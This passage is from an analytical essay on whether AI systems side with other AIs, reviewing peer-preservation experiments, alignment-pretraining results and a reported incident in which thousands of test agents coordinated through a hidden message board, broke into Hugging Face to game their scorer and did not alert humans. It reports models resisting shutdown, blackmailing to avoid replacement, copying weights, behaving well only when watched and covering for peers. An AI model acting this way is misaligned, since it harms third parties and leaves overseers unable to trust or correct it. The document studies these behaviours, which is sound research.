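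The result points to a general reluctance to harm a colleague, especially a helpful one, because models acting out of solidarity with other AIs should have protected the AI more often than the employee. It does not rule out a smaller preference for AIs. The replication reports 50 runs per condition, and at rates near 25 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 17 percentage points.

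The comparison also matters for how people classify this behaviour. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* arranges the findings in three stages: models that resist changes to themselves, models that resort to blackmail when someone threatens to replace them, and models that protect other models. The order could suggest that self-interest is widening into loyalty to AIs as a group. But if models protect human employees just as readily, the third stage may have little to do with the first two.

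The replication also found that more room to reason increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to show more of it. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the total rate of misbehaviour hardly changed across three stages of later training (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but weight copying became less common and behaving well only under observation became more common. A single stable motive would probably have produced a more regular pattern across models.

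Role-play could account for some of this. The scenarios present a trusted colleague, an order that will destroy it and a chance to save it in secret, a familiar plot in fiction about machines. A model trained on many such stories may just be continuing this one.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Pretraining* that training text about AI can change how a model behaves. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, fairly small by current standards, and varied what the training text contained about AI. They gave each version thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In one situation, the model was designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

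The version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent. Adding documents about AIs that behaved badly raised it to 51 per cent, and adding documents about AIs that behaved well reduced it to 9 per cent. The good examples also improved the model's choices in situations the added documents had not covered, while the bad examples made no difference there. Differences persisted after the researchers trained all the versions further to be safe and helpful, although the version trained on examples of bad behaviour then did better than the ordinary one.

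These were multiple-choice answers from small models, so they do not show that a leading model would join other AIs because it had read that AIs would unite. They do suggest that human predictions could be partly responsible for any group feeling that emerged among AIs. People who write about AI might therefore teach solidarity without meaning to, unlike the Stuttgart delegates, who set out to teach it.

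The shutdown experiments come closest to setting a shared position against a tie, because the model had to disobey its user to save another AI. But the user lost little when it did. The researchers varied how cooperative the other agent had been, not who had built it, and no model had to act against the interests of the company it worked for to save a competitor's system.

### The Hugging Face incident

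In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents acted together without permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Some found a way to leave messages for each other, and a few days later a large group broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the records.

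METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Among agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

METR concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the test would score them so that they could pass it by cheating. Of the 100 agents it analyzed that joined during the busiest period, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The agents believed that the scorer would check the record of their work for cheating. OpenAI was not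 using such a check, so much of their effort was unnecessary.

The agents were nevertheless generous to one another. They wrote about their "peers" and "the collective", and shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. METR noticed no free-riding, although each agent could have let the others do the work. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, to get information for the rest, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective".

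Most of the volunteers probably gave up little. Recruiters looked for agents running out of budget, and many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances of passing. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed after others urged it on and it decided its own chances might be close to zero. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments prepared to run it, but withdrew after judging the risk to its own task too high. METR describes the volunteers' reasoning as substantially altruistic, and some of it was. But an agent's willingness to give up a task it expects to fail does not show that it would put the group before a task it could complete.

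The incident is also evidence about AI systems' ties to their deployments. The agents' instructions told them to use only one specified weakness in the target software, and many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One declined to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system and ask for access, because it regarded this as unwanted contact or manipulation. The agent that had suggested the plan then dropped it. Such restraint was rare. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. But most of them wanted a passing score, the goal their deployment had given them. They disobeyed their instructions in order to succeed at their task, so they had not abandoned their deployment for the sake of other AIs.

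Training may explain why the agents were willing to cooperate. A researcher told METR that they had learned to work with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this. About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same developer and faced the same obstacle in the same test. The incident therefore supports the argument that copies of a model can easily coordinate. It does not show solidarity across developers, because the attack did not bring rival companies' agents together, although METR mentions that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. The agents were not trying to escape human control, and no owner or government had an interest in setting some of them against the others.

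METR's own investigation provides a smaller piece of evidence. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious changes under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model was lying but could not rule it out. The model might be lenient towards other AIs, or it might adopt the perspective of whatever it reads, even a human criminal's diary. Having it analyse similar records of human hackers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

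### A test of position against tie

The missing experiment would make a model choose between its own side and another AI when helping the AI meant a real loss. Suppose two companies are competing for a contract and each uses an AI agent. Each agent must inspect the other's work and report any breach of the safety rules, and both have committed a minor breach. If only one agent reports the other, its company will win the contract and the other agent's owner will shut that agent down. If neither reports, both agents will keep running, but each company will give up its chance of an advantage.

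This would be an assurance problem like the one Herreros describes for the socialist parties. The agents would be in the same position, because humans can shut down either of them, and each would have a tie to an owner who gains if it reports the other's breach. Each could report the breach honestly, openly refuse to report it, or conceal it. An open refusal would be like abstaining on the war credits, while concealment would put the other AI ahead of the owner.

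Explaining the choice would require several versions of the experiment. One would replace the other agent with a human contractor who would lose their job. The other agent could also be a copy of the same model, a different model from the same developer, or a rival developer's model, from the same country or abroad. In some runs, the owner would gain nothing from the report. The model might also receive reliable news that the other agent had already reported or concealed the breach, or no news. Changing the name that the system prompt gives the model would help detect role-play.

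| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It conceals the breach equally often for AIs and humans | A general reluctance to harm others |
| It conceals the breach for its own copies but not for other models | Similarity between copies |
| It conceals the breach for a rival's AI more often than for a human, even when its owner loses by it | Solidarity based on a shared position |
| It conceals the breach only after learning that the other agent did so | It had been holding back for lack of assurance |
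| Its choice changes with the name in the system prompt | Role-play, or a loyalty that follows the name |
| It reports the breach in every version | A tie to its owner, or a trained habit of honesty |

The last result would need a further test, because an honest report also benefits the owner. In a second scenario, the other agent would be innocent and the company would profit from a false accusation. A model loyal above all to its owner would lie, while an honest one would clear its rival.

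Researchers could also vary how the companies treat their agents, for example by giving some endless repetitive work and repeatedly threatening to replace them. Marxists expected grievances to make workers aware of what they had in common. If such treatment made a model more likely to protect a rival's AI, but no more likely to protect a human contractor, that would be some evidence of the same process. The model might also be imitating accounts of strikes in its training data.

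The experiment would be large but feasible. Detecting a rise in concealment from 20 to 30 per cent takes about 290 runs per condition at the usual standards of statistical reliability. Four kinds of AI counterpart, two levels of benefit to the owner and three states of knowledge make 24 conditions, or about 7,000 runs for each model, before adding the human comparison. Lehr and colleagues ran about 41,000 queries, though theirs were much shorter than these runs would be.

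Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the International AI Safety Report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which poses a harder problem. A model that recognised the experiment might report the breach because it expected its developer to approve, or conceal the breach because the scenario resembled a story about machines siding with each other. Researchers could hide the choice inside a long, ordinary task and compare the results with runs in which they told the model it was being tested. Records of real dealings between rival companies' agents would be better evidence, but both companies would have to agree to share them.
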